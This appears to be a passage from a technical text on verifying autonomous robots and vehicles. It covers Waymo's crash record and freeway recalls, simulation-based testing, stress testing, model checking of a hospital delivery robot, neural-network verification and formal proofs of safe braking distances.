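A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven far enough to settle the comparison for injuries. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, according to company figures that Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

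Waymo (2026) also estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies that human drivers would have had about 1,030 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 185 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%, so chance can't explain a difference this large. An independent study, which TechSpot described in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, also found a lower rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

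Evidence about deaths is much more limited. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

In spring 2026, Waymo's software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At least 13 such incidents occurred before the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July. California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November.

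The problem returned, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 11 November and that the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" despite corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued another recall, covering 4,488 cars, but had no lasting remedy beyond keeping them off freeways.

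The ban can be justified even though the crash record is good, because the two concern different clauses. Entering a closed lane violates a safety clause whether or not anyone gets hurt, as does the hospital robot entering a closed ward. None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, but this doesn't show that entering closed lanes is harmless. By the zero-failure bound, eleven incidents without an injury are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incident.

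An average over many miles can also hide differences between places. In the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), and an earlier edition of Waymo's safety data compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets. A test of a fix for construction closures depends on how many closures the updated cars meet, not how many miles they drive. Showing that they enter fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without an entry.

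Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised the problem of updates with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of the miles. The crash record is still good evidence that the fleet has been safer than human drivers on the roads it used. But it became available only after the cars were carrying passengers, too late to help decide whether to let them start. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by a separate safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

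### Where simulated trips can mislead

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time could finish the hospital's 750 hours of driving in 45 minutes. But its results apply to the real corridor only if its scenarios and physics match the corridor's.

Scenarios written by engineers tend to leave out situations the engineers didn't think of. Simulated visitors may walk in straight lines at a steady speed, while real ones stop to read signs, turn round and let go of a child's hand. Real trials can also be unrepresentative if the people in the corridor are staff who know the robot and step aside for it.

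Errors in a simulator's physics affect every run. Suppose the simulated robot brakes at 1 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 0.7 m/s² on a freshly mopped floor. From full speed, the real robot needs 0.71 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. A policy that always leaves a 10 cm margin in simulation could pass a million simulated trips and still hit someone on the wet floor. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the policy performs in the simulator, but they can't correct the simulator's errors. Even one setting can matter a great deal, as the choice between sliding and blocking walls did in Pham and colleagues' navigation tests.

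*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation with real driving by repeating selected simulated tests with a self-driving car on a test track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing dangerous tests, but it gave false alarms and missed some real danger.

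Some simulators can produce different results from the same scenario. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated identical scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA and found that vehicles and pedestrians could follow different paths each time. Heavy load on the computer and collisions between simulated objects increased the variation. If an engineer replays a failed run after a repair and the failure doesn't recur, the repair may have worked, or the simulator may have produced a slightly different run. Running the unrepaired software several times on the same scenario shows how reliably the failure recurs.

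Counting runs doesn't work for a task clause without a deadline, because no finite recording can violate it. Tests can confirm that the robot arrived on particular trips, but if it hasn't arrived when the recording ends, it might still arrive later. If an evaluator stops each run after ten minutes and counts the unfinished ones as failures, they have added a ten-minute deadline, which then belongs in the specification. If a patrol robot must keep visiting two rooms forever, a finite recording can't confirm success either.

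### Searching for failures

Random test runs consist mostly of easy cases. Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up, which is the best answer to the calculations by Butler and Finelli and by Kalra and Paddock of how much testing it takes to demonstrate reliability. Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is.

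The first task is called falsification. It treats the search for a counterexample as an optimisation problem:

1. Choose the parameters of the environment that may vary, and their ranges.
2. Simulate a run and score how close it came to a violation, usually by its robustness.
3. Let an optimiser use the scores so far to choose parameters that should give a lower score.
4. Repeat until the score falls below zero, which is a counterexample, or the time runs out.

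Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 1 m/s when a visitor steps out of a side door between 2 m and 10 m ahead and walks towards it at up to 1 m/s. The robot brakes when a person is 2 m away, but a fault means it takes 0.3 s to recognise someone who has just appeared. Clause 1's robustness is zero for every collision, so it is a poor score for the optimiser. A better score is the distance left between the robot and the visitor when the robot stops, which is negative if they would have overlapped by then.

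| Run | Distance to door (m) | Walking speed (m/s) | Remaining gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.10 |

The search finds the collision on its fifth run. The collision happens only if the visitor appears less than 2.1 m away and walks at nearly full speed. If all distances and speeds in the ranges are equally likely, it happens on one trip in 2,080, and a set of 200 random trips would miss it 91% of the time.

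The second run shows how a search can get stuck. Moving the door from 6 m to 4 m made no difference, because in both cases the robot had recognised the visitor long before it needed to brake. An optimiser that only made small changes to the distance would find no improvement and might stop. Practical tools therefore mix small changes with jumps to untried parts of the range.

### Finding the most likely failure

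A falsifier may return a failure that would almost never happen, such as a sensor that detects nothing for a full second just as three visitors converge on the robot. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures instead. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) to find situations where software that warns pilots about nearby aircraft fails to prevent a near collision.

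The method lets a learning algorithm control the surroundings. At each time step, the algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a change in the visitor's speed or a missed sensor reading. It gets a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If a run ends without a failure, it gets a further penalty based on how far the run was from a failure. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

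In the corridor, a visitor who steps out 2.15 m away at full walking speed leaves the robot 5 cm to spare. If the sensors miss one reading, the robot brakes 0.05 s later. In that time the robot and the visitor each move 5 cm closer, which turns the 5 cm margin into a 5 cm overlap. If the sensors miss 1% of readings, a single miss is far more likely than 12 misses in a row, which have a probability of 10⁻²⁴ if misses are independent. The falsification example above could not have found this failure because missed readings were not among its parameters.

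These likelihoods come from a model of how people and sensors behave. If missed readings come in bursts, for instance when sunlight hits the sensor, a long gap is much more likely than calculated, and the algorithm will wrongly avoid it.

### Estimating a small probability with fewer runs

After finding a failure, the hospital still doesn't know how often it will happen. Importance sampling estimates this by making dangerous cases more common in the tests. It then corrects for this by weighting each run by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the tests.

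Suppose the engineer runs 200 trips with the visitor appearing only between 2 m and 2.2 m away and walking at 0.9 to 1 m/s. These conditions make up 1/400 of the original ranges, so each run has a weight of 1/400. About 38 of the 200 trips end in a collision, and the estimated failure rate is

(38 ÷ 200) × (1 ÷ 400) = 0.000475, or about 1 in 2,100.

The true rate in this example is 1 in 2,080. Ordinary random testing would need about 100,000 trips to reach the same precision.

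This saving depends on already knowing where the failures are. If the robot also collided with people who appear 7 m away, the 200 trips would never reveal it, and the estimate would be too low. A safer design draws perhaps 10% of the test trips from the full range of distances. The weights must also reflect how often people appear at each distance in the real corridor. If the busiest door is where the robot has just 2 m of warning, and the weights don't account for this, collisions will be much more frequent than estimated.

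In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used importance sampling to test a model of an automated car when a human driver cuts in front of it. They took the normal pattern of lane changes from recorded driving in Michigan, made risky lane changes more frequent, and used weights to correct the results for that change. With this method, 1,000 simulated miles could replace roughly 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary simulation for estimating the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries.

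A speed-up like this would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between about 14,000 and 140,000, but only if it applied to every kind of fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues studied only one type of encounter, the cut-in. A search built around cut-ins would not have presented Waymo's cars with a closed freeway lane.

### When a search finds nothing

If a falsifier runs 10,000 simulations without finding a violation, the engineer can't apply the 3/*n* bound and claim a failure rate below 0.03%. The bound requires independent runs drawn from the conditions of real use, and the optimiser selected each run using the results of earlier ones. The result shows only that this search found no failure within these ranges in 10,000 runs. In the corridor example, more runs would not have tested a visitor who steps out 1 m away, because the range started at 2 m.

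A search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety if the search is good at finding faults. Engineers can test this by adding faults on purpose. If they slow the braking in one copy of the software and shrink the robot's outline in another, and the search quickly finds collisions in both, its failure to find one in the original is more reassuring. Faults that produce no warning signs remain hard to find. For example, the software might fail only when a ward closes at the exact moment the robot recalculates its route. Runs in which the ward closes up to a second earlier or later would look normal, so the optimiser would have no low scores to guide it. An exhaustive search of a model can rule out such a fault, but only within the model.

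Physical tests are needed for whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. A simulator that gives the robot everyone's exact position can't reveal that its sensors fail to detect a glass door or mistake a reflection in a polished floor for a person. Similarly, a simulation that gave Waymo's software a correct list of closed lanes would not have revealed the software's failure to recognise them. Trials in a real corridor also reveal worn brakes, lost network connections and children who run up to look at the robot. Engineers can then use measurements from these trials to correct the simulator's braking distances, rate of missed readings and visitor walking patterns before the next search.

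## Checking every choice in a model of the robot

A test run follows one sequence of events, such as a visitor stepping out of a particular door at a particular moment. Model checking covers every sequence of events that a model allows. The engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states, with transitions showing which state can follow which. A program called a model checker then either establishes that every run of the model satisfies a formula or returns a counterexample. The usual method for temporal logic has five steps:

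1. Write the policy and the surroundings as states and transitions. Where people have a choice, the state gets one transition for each thing they might do.
2. Negate the formula and turn the result into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run state by state and accepts only runs that violate the original formula.
3. Combine the automaton with the model. Each combined state records both the state of the model and the state of the automaton.
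4. Search the combined graph for a run that the automaton accepts.
5. Return that run as a counterexample or, if there is none, report that the formula holds.

### A robot that yields at a door

The hospital robot must pass through a narrow doorway to reach the delivery point. Its policy is to enter if the doorway is clear and to wait outside if someone is in it. The model assumes that nobody steps into the doorway while the robot is there. It leaves out continuous motion, so it cannot be used to check whether a real robot could brake in time if someone did.

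| State | Robot | Doorway | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting outside | Clear | 2 (a person gets in first) or 3 (the robot enters) |
| 2 | Waiting outside | Person in it | 1 (the person leaves) or 2 (someone is still there) |
| 3 | In the doorway | No person | 4 |
| 4 | Delivered | Irrelevant | 4 |

"Never touch anyone" is `G ¬contact`, where `contact` means the robot and a person are in the doorway together. The negation is `F contact`. Its automaton stays in a starting state until contact occurs, then moves to an accepting state and remains there. The model checker begins with state 1, adds states 2 and 3, then state 4, and finds no more. None of these four states involves contact, so the safety clause holds on every run, however long.

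"Eventually deliver" is `F delivered`, and its negation is `G ¬delivered`. The automaton for the negation has a single accepting state and rejects a run as soon as the robot delivers. A violation is an infinite run, so checking for one requires a rule for accepting infinite runs. A Büchi automaton, the standard type for this, accepts an infinite run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. In a finite graph, the model checker therefore looks for a loop that contains an accepting state and that the robot can reach from the start.

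Combining this automaton with the model removes state 4. State 3 then has no next state, but two loops remain. Someone may stand in the doorway forever (2, 2, 2, …), or the robot may keep yielding to one person after another (1, 2, 1, 2, …). Each loop is a counterexample, so the task clause fails.

Assuming that the doorway always becomes clear again, `G F clear`, rules out only the loop in which a person never moves. In the other loop, the doorway is clear infinitely often, but somebody always gets in ahead of the robot. Limiting the total time people can block the doorway rules out both loops. With a limit of four steps per trip, the model needs a counter from 0 to 4, which increases the number of states from 4 to 19. The only loops left are those after delivery, so `F delivered` holds, and the longest run to delivery takes ten steps.

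The loop of yielding also exposes a gap in the hospital's specification. Clause 6 does not require the robot to call a porter until it has been obstructed for 20 s without a break. If people pass through the doorway one at a time, with a second between them, the robot never has to call. Clause 5 lets it wait while someone is in the way, and once assumption B fails, the deadline no longer applies. The robot could therefore wait outside the door all afternoon without breaking any clause. One remedy is to require the robot to call once it has waited for a total of 60 s on one trip.

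### Letting counterexamples supply the assumptions

In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet used counterexamples to find out what a drone's policy depended on. The drone inspects pylons, and its policy is a table with 16 variables, such as whether the battery is low and whether an obstacle blocks the path. The variables have 221,184 possible combinations of values, and the table assigns one of 17 actions to each. The researchers wanted to verify that the drone lands only in approved zones, never flies without permission, always notifies its operator of certain problems and, in normal circumstances, eventually completes the inspection.

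They began with no assumptions about the surroundings. In that model, a drone on the ground could be in the air a moment later without having taken off. Whenever the model checker returned a counterexample, they looked for the missing assumption, added it and ran the check again. Some of these assumptions are plain physics, for example that the drone changes location only while flying. Others are conditions an operator needs to know about. The drone can't notify anyone if its communication link is down, so one assumption is that the link never fails completely.

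A policy of this kind works with labels such as "battery low", which other software derives from measurements. In that study, Dinh and Holvoet assumed that the labels were always correct. Their companion paper, *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, included the conversion from measurements to labels in the model. The hospital robot would benefit from this too. If someone has entered 0.2 m instead of 2 m as the distance for `obstructed`, checking the model can reveal the mistake only if the model includes that distance.

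The extra detail makes it harder to check every run. Distances and battery levels can take infinitely many values. The engineer can round them to a limited set of whole numbers, which makes the model finite but less accurate. If the engineer keeps them exact, the tool in the companion paper searches runs only up to a chosen length, so it may miss a longer counterexample.

### Why models grow so quickly

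Each new variable multiplies the number of possible states. Suppose a model of the 60 m corridor records positions to the nearest 5 cm and speeds to the nearest 0.05 m/s. The robot has 1,200 positions and 21 speeds, while a person, who can walk either way, has 1,200 positions and 41 speeds. Together they have about 1.2 billion states, and a second person raises the total to about 60 trillion.

The usual remedy is abstraction, which merges states whose differences don't matter to the formula. The door model reduces 1,200 robot positions to "outside", "in the doorway" and "delivered". For a safety clause, the abstract model should allow everything the detailed one allows, and it may allow more. Then, if no run of the abstract model breaks the clause, no run of the detailed model does either. But a counterexample may be a false alarm, because it may rely on behaviour only the abstract model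 allows. An abstraction that leaves behaviour out is more dangerous because it can hide a real violation.

Model checkers also differ in how they store and search states. Dinh and Holvoet compared five of them, giving each 20 minutes per property. They first checked three properties of a simplified policy with 64 combinations of values, then four properties of the full policy.

| Model checker | How it searches | Simplified policy | Full policy |
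|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | One state at a time | Verified all three, the slowest in 31 s | Verified none |
| SPIN | One state at a time | Verified one | Verified none |
| TLC | One state at a time | Verified all three, each in under 1.5 s | Verified none |
| Alloy | All runs of up to 50 steps, using a logic solver | Verified all three, each in under 0.6 s | Verified all four, each in 1–4 s |
| NuSMV | Large sets of states at once | Verified all three, each in about 0.01 s | Verified all four, each in under 0.6 s |

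A computer can easily handle 221,184 combinations, but before the assumptions rule anything out, any combination can follow any other, which gives about 49 billion transitions. NuSMV avoids listing them by storing compact descriptions of whole sets of states, such as "flying with a low battery", which covers thousands of combinations. Alloy instead encodes whether a violating run of at most 50 steps exists as one large logical formula and passes it to a solver. Its result is weaker than NuSMV's because a violation could take more than 50 steps. The researchers also shortened the policy by replacing the table with one logical condition for each action.

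Dinh and Holvoet studied a single application and do not claim to have written the best possible model for each tool, so this comparison doesn't show that ProB, SPIN and TLC are unsuitable for robots in general.

### A car that indicated right and moved left

TLC did succeed on software for a self-driving car. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) examined a module that Zenuity, a Swedish driving-software company, was developing. A planner requests a left or right lane change, and the module tracks the manoeuvre and passes commands to the steering software. An earlier study had found that the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues tested whether three methods would detect this fault.

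The researchers translated the module by hand into a model for Supremica, a research tool that checks whether a system can get stuck. They built the model to get stuck if the car finished a lane change on the side it had not indicated. Supremica found the fault in less than a second. The model had 1,522,117 reachable states, about seven times the number of combinations in the drone's policy, but each state had only 1.4 transitions on average. Supremica can also simplify the parts of a model before combining them.

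Supremica's counterexample was 43 events long. The researchers also wrote a 250-line model for TLC, which found a violation in five steps. The TLC counterexample is shorter partly because one step in its model covers a whole function of the original program, which Supremica's model splits into several events. An engineer can follow either counterexample to see how the two directions came to differ.

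For the third method, the researchers rewrote the module in SPARK, a programming language whose tools try to prove stated conditions about each part of a program. The tools failed to prove several conditions, including the one about the direction of the lane change. This was inconclusive, because a proof can fail when the code is wrong or when the stated conditions are too weak. SPARK is good at ruling out faults such as division by zero, which would be complicated to include in the other two models.

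All three checks used translations of the original MATLAB code. A mistake in translation could create a false alarm or hide a real fault, and the model also needs updating whenever programmers change the software.

### Does the model match the program?

In *Verification of the ROS NavFn planner using executable specification languages*, Martin-Martin, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) studied NavFn, a widely used route planner from the navigation package Nav2. NavFn divides a map into cells, estimates each cell's distance from the goal, and then draws a path that follows the falling distances. It is written in C++, and the researchers found no suitable tool for verifying it directly, so they rewrote it in Dafny and Maude, two languages that have verification tools. They then tested their translation systematically.

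The researchers ran the original C++ planner and its Dafny and Maude rewrites on 121,409 routes across 101 maps to check that all three behaved the same way. The Dafny version's paths matched the C++ planner's bit for bit. The Maude version uses more precise arithmetic, so the researchers allowed small differences in position and ignored places where a path oscillated between two points. They also confirmed that both rewrites searched the map in the same order as the original. These results are strong evidence that the programs match, though tests can't establish it for every map.

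The researchers used Dafny to prove that every point on any path the planner returns lies in an obstacle-free cell. The proof holds for maps of any size and takes Dafny about 32 seconds to check, but it required 259 annotations in the code. Maude's model checker needs less human work but handles only one map and one route at a time. For each test route, the model checker confirmed that the planner's search queues never contained an obstacle and that the planner didn't start drawing a path until it had calculated a distance for the starting point.

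The Dafny proof covers a safety clause but not the matching task clause. It shows only that any path the planner returns avoids obstacles, so a planner that always reported an error would pass. NavFn can fail to return a path because it stops after a set number of attempts, and an oscillation can use up all of them.

The test routes also showed that NavFn doesn't always choose the best path. About 1.9% of the paths contained a turn of more than 90°, not counting oscillations. On one map, the planner chose a lane that was 700 units worse than the alternative by its own measure. The researchers don't count this as a fault, because NavFn's designers accepted worse paths in return for speed. But the hospital robot has only 4 s to spare on a difficult trip, so a detour could still make a delivery late.

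### Every obstacle layout within set bounds

A check on one map doesn't cover a trolley parked in the corridor tomorrow. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues addressed this by making the obstacle layout part of the search. They used an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Their example is a drone that follows a fixed policy through a three-dimensional grid, climbing over obstacles and going around no-fly zones.

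The engineer sets the number of obstacles and no-fly zones, the range of sizes and positions for each, and the maximum number of steps. The solver then looks for a layout within these ranges, and a flight through it under this policy, that violates the requirements. For safety, the drone must stay clear of obstacles and no-fly zones, keep below the altitude limit and not exhaust its battery. To be effective, it must also land at its destination within the step limit. If a violation exists, the solver returns the layout and the flight. If none exists, the policy meets the requirements for every layout within the ranges.

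One query can cover a vast number of layouts. Within the researchers' published ranges for obstacles away from the drone's route, two obstacles and two no-fly zones can be arranged in more than 10^16 ways, which would take over 300 years to test at a million per second. On a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 cells, the solver found no violations in the 7,908 queries it completed with obstacles away from the route, and a violation in each of the 4,861 it completed with obstacles on or near the route. No query on this grid took longer than 7.5 s.

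These results are better evidence of the solver's speed than of the drone's safety. In the violation-free case that the paper explains in detail, both obstacles and both no-fly zones lay beyond the drone's whole trajectory, so a collision was impossible. The violations are more useful. In one, a no-fly zone lay across the start of the route, and the solver found the violation in 0.41 s. But a violation shows only that at least one layout in the range makes the policy fail, not how many do.

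The guarantee doesn't cover a fifth obstacle if the query allows four, an obstacle outside the permitted range, or a failure after the last step. The model omits moving obstacles, speed and the mechanics of flight. It checks the drone's position only at grid points, so the drone could clip an obstacle between two grid points without the solver detecting it.

The limit on steps matters less for a clause with a deadline. A search that covers the hospital robot's full 90 s will catch any late delivery, but it needs 1,800 steps, one for each decision. Alloy's limit of 50 steps would cover only 2.5 s, so the engineer would need a model with much longer steps.

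### The probability of arriving on time

In the door model, an endless stream of people counts as a violation, however unlikely it is. If the engineer can estimate how often each transition happens, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of delivering by a deadline. Suppose that, on a quiet day, someone gets into the clear doorway before the robot 30% of the time, and a blocked doorway has a 50% chance of clearing at each step. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 in state 1 and moves it along the transitions one step at a time. After one step, 0.7 is in state 3 and 0.3 is in state 2. After two steps, 0.7 is in state 4, and states 1 and 2 have 0.15 each.

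| Steps allowed | Chance of delivery on a quiet day | Chance if people get in first 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 81% | 52% |
| 6 | 90% | 65% |
| 8 | 95% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 81% |

The robot can still get stuck in the loop of yielding in this model, but the probability of it staying there forever is zero. "Eventually deliver" therefore holds with probability 1 on both kinds of day, even though the medicine may arrive too late for the patient. The deadline figures are more informative, but they depend heavily on the estimate of how people behave. If the engineer can't estimate this, the model checker can leave people's choices open and calculate the lowest chance of delivery over everything they might do. In the door model that chance is zero, because people could always choose to block the robot.

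Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, compared such predictions with the behaviour of real robots. Their tool, VIPARS, analyses the robot's program to find how each cycle changes the variables, then applies that change repeatedly to a probability distribution for the robot's position. It does this without listing states. The distribution is a weighted sum of bell curves, with a spread based on measurements of the real robot's motion. If the robot would detect an obstacle from only some of the positions in the distribution, VIPARS steers that part of the distribution away from the obstacle and moves the rest on towards the goal.

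In the first mission, two robots took turns advancing through a laboratory with one to three rubbish bins in their way. The researchers knew only roughly where the bins might be when they used VIPARS to predict the outcome. In the 100 trials that followed, the robots succeeded about 99% of the time at the edge of the range in which VIPARS had predicted certain success.

The predictions were much less accurate for deadlines that the robot might or might not meet. In another mission, a single robot followed a series of waypoints, using a map and a laser scanner to work out its position. For a deadline of 415 s, VIPARS predicted an 18% chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 76% of its trials. With 50 trials, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

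A small error in timing can produce a large error in probability when the deadline is close to the typical arrival time. Suppose a model predicts that the hospital robot averages 86 s per trip on busy days, with a standard deviation of 3 s. About 91% of its trips would meet the 90 s deadline. If the real average is 90 s, only half would. Lyons and colleagues recommend avoiding missions whose criteria fall in this uncertain range, or changing the robot, its sensors or its speed limits until the prediction is close to certain.

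The tool can also show whether a robot needs a particular piece of software. On one route, VIPARS predicted that a robot relying only on its wheel measurements would always fail because of collisions. This result can depend strongly on small changes to the route. When the researchers moved the final waypoints by 15 cm in the model, VIPARS predicted that the robot could complete the route without the map-based software. They did not test this prediction on a real robot.

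### Checking a neural network over a region of inputs

A learned policy is usually a neural network, which has no written rules for an engineer to copy into a model. The engineer can still ask whether the network makes an acceptable decision for *every* combination of sensor readings within a given range. That range contains infinitely many combinations, so a verifier has to analyse the network's arithmetic instead of trying them one by one.

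Consider a tiny network with two forward distance sensors that read *a* and *b* metres. It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

- The first neuron calculates max(0, *a* − *b*).
- The second neuron calculates max(0, *b* − *a*).
- The network adds the two results and subtracts 1.2. The robot drives on if the total is positive and brakes otherwise.

The safety requirement is that the robot brakes whenever both readings are between 0 and 1 m. A verifier first calculates the range of each neuron separately. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between −1.2 and +0.8. This is inconclusive because part of that range is positive.

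The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so the total is at most −0.2. The other case is symmetrical. The robot therefore brakes for every pair of readings in the region. If the network subtracted 0.9 instead of 1.2, the readings *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would be a counterexample, with a total of +0.1.

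The network passes the safety check but would be useless for deliveries, so a task requirement needs its own check. Suppose the robot should drive on whenever both readings are above 2 m. If both are 5 m, the total is −1.2 and the robot brakes in an empty corridor.

Each extra neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 40 neurons could produce about a trillion. Verifiers avoid most of the splits because, within a small region of inputs, many neurons are always zero or always positive. Queries are hard when many neurons could be either zero or positive within the region.

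Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, applied this kind of verification to policies for a small robot that navigates without a map. They trained many policies in similar ways and used a verifier to choose between them, rejecting those that could collide with an obstacle or get stuck in a loop, such as turning left and right forever. They also used it to identify overly cautious policies that would miss shorter routes. Experiments with a real robot confirmed that the rejected policies were flawed.

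Navigation policies that read a few distance sensors can be very small. Verifiers that use graphics processors to calculate bounds, such as the open-source α,β-CROWN, can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. The vision-language-action models that control some robot arms are much larger, such as OpenVLA-oft, which has about seven billion parameters.

Camera images also make the requirement harder to write. "An obstacle less than 1 m ahead" corresponds to a simple range of readings from a distance sensor, but no simple range of pixel values covers every image of a person standing 1 m away. Engineers often check small changes to a particular image instead, such as slightly different brightness. A successful check covers images close to the original, but not images of a different person in a different corridor.

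Even with distance sensors, a check over a region of inputs usually covers only one decision. The tiny network brakes when both readings are below 1 m, but a robot travelling at full speed towards an approaching person has to start braking at just over 1.5 m. To rule out a collision, the engineer also has to work out how far the robot and the person move before it stops.

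## Proving that safe motion still reaches the goal

Whether a robot hits someone depends on how far both of them travel before the robot stops, and that distance varies with speed, braking power and reaction time. Each of these can take infinitely many values, but a proof can cover them all at once by representing each quantity as a symbol. Mitsch and colleagues used this method to prove that a wheeled robot among moving obstacles is always stationary when it touches anyone, and that a robot this cautious can still reach its goal. With the hospital robot's figures, their formulas show that it can always obey its first safety clause, but that in tight spaces it has to drive too slowly to meet the 90 s deadline.

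### One model for the program and the motion

The hospital robot's software issues a new command every 0.05 s, and between commands the robot's position and speed change smoothly. Mitsch and colleagues put both kinds of change into one model, called a hybrid program. It is a loop with three parts, which can repeat any number of times:

1. **Obstacles choose.** Each obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to a limit.
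2. **The robot chooses.** It may always brake fully. If it is standing still, it may stay where it is. If its distance from the nearest obstacle passes a test, it may also pick a new curve and accelerate.
3. **Everything moves.** Equations of motion, such as *p*′ = *v* and *v*′ = *a*, describe how position changes with speed and speed with acceleration. They run for any length of time up to the robot's reaction time, and then the loop starts again.

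The model doesn't specify which of the permitted options the robot takes. It follows the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method of obstacle avoidance. The algorithm first discards every combination of speed and turning rate that would leave the robot unable to stop in time, then picks the remaining one that best serves the robot's goal. Mitsch and colleagues left out the second step and proved that all the remaining combinations are safe. An engineer can therefore change how the robot chooses its route without redoing the safety proof.

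The language for stating results about hybrid programs is differential dynamic logic. It has two ways to talk about runs:

- `[robot] p` means that p is true at the end of all runs of the model.
- `⟨robot⟩ p` means that p is true at the end of at least one run.

A run of the model can end after any number of loops and partway through a movement, so "at the end of all runs" covers every moment of every trip. The hospital's clause 1 becomes `start → [robot] (moving → gap > 0)`. This means that from any permitted starting state, whatever the robot and the people choose, the gap between them is positive whenever the robot is moving.

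A statement about arrival can take the weaker form `start → ⟨robot⟩ arrived`. Proving this shows that the safety rules leave the robot at least one way to reach its goal. It doesn't show that the robot will take it, since a policy of always standing still is consistent with the statement.

Passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave obstacles room to stop, needs both forms. For all runs of the robot, once it has stopped, there must be some run in which the obstacle stops without hitting the robot.

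### How much room the robot needs

The test in the second part of the loop checks for a minimum distance, which is derived from the worst case: the robot has just decided to accelerate while driving straight at a person who is walking straight towards it. The robot has speed *v*, maximum acceleration *A*, braking power *b* and reaction time *ε*, and the person's top speed is *V*.

**Braking.** The robot takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop from speed *v*, and covers *v*²/2*b* on the way.

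The robot might not make another decision for *ε* seconds, its reaction time. In that time it travels *εv* + *Aε*²/2 and gains speed. The extra speed lengthens its braking distance by *A*/*b* times the distance it travelled in those *ε* seconds.

After the decision, the robot takes *ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b* seconds to stop. In that time, the person can approach by a distance of *V*(*ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*).

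For the hospital robot, *A* and *b* are 1 m/s², *V* is 1 m/s and *ε* is 0.05 s. At 1 m/s, the three terms are:

| Term | Formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | *v*²/2*b* | 0.50 m |
| Reaction time | (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*) | 0.10 m |
| The person's approach | *V*(*ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*) | 1.10 m |

The robot may therefore accelerate only if it is at least about 0.60 m from a fixed obstacle and 1.70 m from a person. If it has already started to brake, 1.50 m from a person is enough.

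Nearly two thirds of the 1.70 m comes from the person's walking, which continues until the robot stops. Stronger brakes therefore help far more than faster software. Halving the reaction time saves 10 cm, while doubling the braking power saves 80 cm.

### The invariant that carries the proof

A trip of 90 s contains 1,800 decisions, and the proof has to cover trips of any length. Mitsch and colleagues handled this with a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true each time the loop runs. Their invariant for passive safety is that, while the robot is moving,

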